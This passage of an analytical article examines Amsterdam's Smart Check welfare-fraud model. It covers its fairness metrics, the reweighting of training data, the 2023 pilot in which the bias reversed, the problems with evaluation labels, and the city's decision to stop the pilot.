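| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
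| False positive rate | Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose the false positive share because it considered a needless investigation a burden that should fall evenly on all groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as measuring the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people. The choice seems reasonable. It was also practical, because the city could calculate the false positive share by checking only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing which unflagged ones were sound.

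But the false positive share can understate the difference for honest applicants. Non-Dutch applicants as a whole were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people with sound applications, the ratio was 1.7.

The city couldn't sensibly have equalised the false positive share and the false discovery rate at once. The two are linked:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

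If two groups have the same share of applicants wrongly flagged and the same share of flags that are wrong, they must also have the same share flagged. The published rates imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were investigation-worthy. Suppose the city had kept the flags on Dutch applicants, where 34.6% were flagged and 39.6% of the flags were wrong, and matched those rates for non-Dutch applicants. About 60% of flags would then be right in each group. But because 60% of non-Dutch applications were investigation-worthy, random selection would be right about as often, so the city would have had to replace the model with something close to random selection for non-Dutch applicants.

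Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off between fairness measures by calling it mathematically guaranteed. The lottery would narrow the gap on all four measures, although nobody would want a model that worked this way. The conflict would largely disappear if the two groups had the same share of applications worth investigating. The two shares may have been closer than 47% and 60%, because staff decided which applications were worth investigating, and those figures include any bias in their decisions.

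Those two percentages, 13.7% and 17.7%, are also far above the 7% that the old process flagged, so they can't describe an ordinary mix of applications. The article's text doesn't identify the dataset they come from. The gap between them matches the 30% difference that Lighthouse Reports gives for the 2021–22 test, but percentages this high seem more likely to come from the training data.

A newer Dutch guideline starts with statistical parity. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), from TNO, a research organisation that helped to write the guideline, says that if 10% of the population has a migration background, a similar proportion of the people selected should too. An organisation that finds a significant difference must justify it or revise its approach. The guideline is voluntary and presents this as a minimum. Statistical parity is a useful first check because it needs no labels,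 and it would have revealed the difference between 34.6% and 53.0% before anyone re-investigated a file. But without labels, it can't show whether the flags were right.

### Reweighting the training data

The city then tried to remove the bias by changing the weight of each training case. Among people who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among people who hadn't merited investigation.

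A hypothetical set of 100 training cases shows how this works. Of 60 Western cases, 28 are investigation-worthy (47%), and of 40 non-Western cases, 24 are (60%). A common method chooses weights that bring both groups to the overall share of 52%:

| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 28 cases, weight 1.11 | 32 cases, weight 0.90 |
| Non-Western | 24 cases, weight 0.87 | 16 cases, weight 1.20 |

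After reweighting, nationality and the label are unrelated in the training data, so the model is less likely to flag people for traits that correlate with being foreign. Reweighting helps correct the original difference if biased caseworkers caused it, but makes the model underestimate the difference if it was real.

The method worked by the city's chosen measure, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. One would expect this, because a model that flags fewer people in one group usually drops its least certain flags first, so the remaining flags are more often right.

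The change also made things worse for parents, who had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city didn't notice because it hadn't checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, worse off. He was right that such bias is hard to detect. If only 60 of 1,600 applicants belong to a group and nine of them are wrongly flagged, the 95% Wilson interval for the group's rate of wrongful flags runs from 8% to 26%.

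Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The city decided to try it on real applicants.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

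The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer. The flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' referrals had been.

If more people were investigated and the same share of investigations was justified, the model presumably found more real problems, but more people were also investigated needlessly. A city that aimed to catch every error might have called this progress, but Amsterdam couldn't, because it had written down beforehand that it wanted fewer investigations.

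Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags mainly to a cut-off that was too low, which follows from training on a sample with a high share of cases that merited investigation. As a rough calculation, suppose 70 of 1,000 applications merit investigation and the model makes errors at the rates published for Dutch applicants. It would correctly flag 31 of the 70 and wrongly flag 240 of the other 930, for a total of 271 flags, almost four times as many as a process that flags 7%. The pilot evidently went better than this, because the share of justified flags didn't fall sharply. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the flags further, but the model would have missed more real problems.

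The reversal of the bias is much harder to explain, and some of it could be due to chance. If there were 800 men and 800 women, and 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women were wrongly flagged, women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the 95% interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about seven percentage points. If both rates were twice as high, with the same group sizes, chance would be very unlikely to explain the same 22% gap. The published accounts give the gap without an interval.

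Applicants in 2023 may also have differed from those in 2021–22, or the reweighting may have overcorrected. The staff who decided whether flags were justified may have been part of the cause too. In the city's tests of its old process, caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, the same pattern as in the pilot. If the staff checking the flags were quicker to clear these groups, that would explain both results. The city could test this by having other investigators judge a mixed batch of files with names and nationalities removed.

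### What happened to unflagged applications

To count the cases that Smart Check missed, the city needed accurate labels for the applications the model passed. For the 2021–22 test, Lighthouse Reports counts an unflagged application as correctly passed if caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate it. This suggests that the labels came from the caseworkers' ordinary decisions. If so, an application that both the model and a caseworker wrongly passed would have counted as a success. The 20% gain in accuracy is therefore difficult to interpret.

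According to the Algorithm Register, unflagged applications in the pilot went to the staff who normally process benefits, who could still refer them for investigation. These staff gave the files a second look but weren't searching for the model's mistakes. Suppose the model had flagged 300 of the 1,600 applications, 120 of them correctly, and the staff had found problems in 20 of the other 1,300. The model's sensitivity would appear to be 86% (120 of 140). If a careful check of 200 random unflagged files found problems in ten, the estimated total would be about 65 of the 1,300, and the sensitivity would be about 65% (120 of 185).

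The accounts also differ on what caseworkers did in the pilot. The Pulitzer Center feature describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Any comparison would then have to use caseworkers' earlier results, which came from different applicants.

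This means the pilot couldn't properly test whether Smart Check was better than a caseworker. It doesn't affect the finding that the bias reversed, because the city's measure uses only flagged applications.

For cases like this, *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks* (Vethman, Schaaphok and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the organisation inspect people chosen at random, perhaps 100 of them, before any pilot. The organisation then checks which of them the model would have flagged and which the inspectors would have picked. Because everyone in the sample is inspected and given a label, it can count the missed cases and false alarms for both the model and the inspectors. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also recommends random samples in fraud detection, partly to monitor discrimination and partly to discover new kinds of fraud (*AI &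 Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands*, 2024).

A sample of 100 would be too small for Amsterdam. If 7% of applications merited investigation, the sample would contain about seven such applications, split between all the groups the city wanted to compare. Vethman and colleagues acknowledge this problem and accept that a random inspection can feel like an accusation, but they were writing about full inspections. Amsterdam had already shown that staff could recheck old applications without consequences for anyone, so it could have added several hundred randomly chosen unflagged applications to that recheck.

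### Which faults the city could have caught earlier

The rise in investigations was the easiest to foresee. The city could have run the retrained model on a month of new applications, without acting on the results, and counted how many it flagged. This requires no labels and would have shown whether the cut-off of 0.56 was roughly right.

The city also seems to have judged the retrained model on the same 2021–22 applications that had revealed the bias. Because those applications had become a discovery sample, the city needed fresh ones to show that the repair would last. The new model would also flag some applications that the old one had passed, and staff would have had to investigate those to label them. The first real confirmation sample came from the live pilot, when mistakes had consequences.

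If the city had set a numerical limit on the difference between groups, it could have calculated how much data it needed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. No finite test can show that two groups have exactly equal rates, but a test can show that the gap is small. Suppose the city had decided that group A's false positive share must not exceed group B's by more than three percentage points. If both true shares were 15%, it would need about 1,750 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the model met this limit. The pilot had fewer than 1,600 altogether. At the pilot's pace, collecting 3,500 applications would have taken six or seven months, or longer if one group was much smaller than the other.

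Better labels would have been harder to get. The city could have had two investigators judge some past cases independently. That would have shown how much the label "investigation-worthy" depended on who was deciding, but not whether the investigators shared a bias.

### The decision to stop

The team wanted to keep testing and improving the model for perhaps another 12 months. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias.

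Ending the live pilot was correct under the release rule, because the model had missed the city's main aims and its mistakes were harming applicants. The rule doesn't settle whether the city should also have abandoned the model. The team's request for more time was reasonable if the further tests were silent, since the cut-off was easy to change and nobody yet knew why the bias had reversed. But the city had already spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte, and the Participation Council had opposed the idea from the start.

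Amsterdam did several things that few organisations do. It tested the model on real applications before letting it affect anyone, and it published a description while the project was under way. It gave journalists enough access to find faults the city had missed, including the effect on parents. It also stopped the project when the results were bad, despite years of work and a team that still believed in the model.

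Vethman and colleagues argue that an organisation should examine the consequences of rejecting an AI system as carefully as those of adopting it. Amsterdam's most unusual step was to measure the bias of its own caseworkers. When it rejected Smart Check, it therefore knew it was returning to a process that, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.
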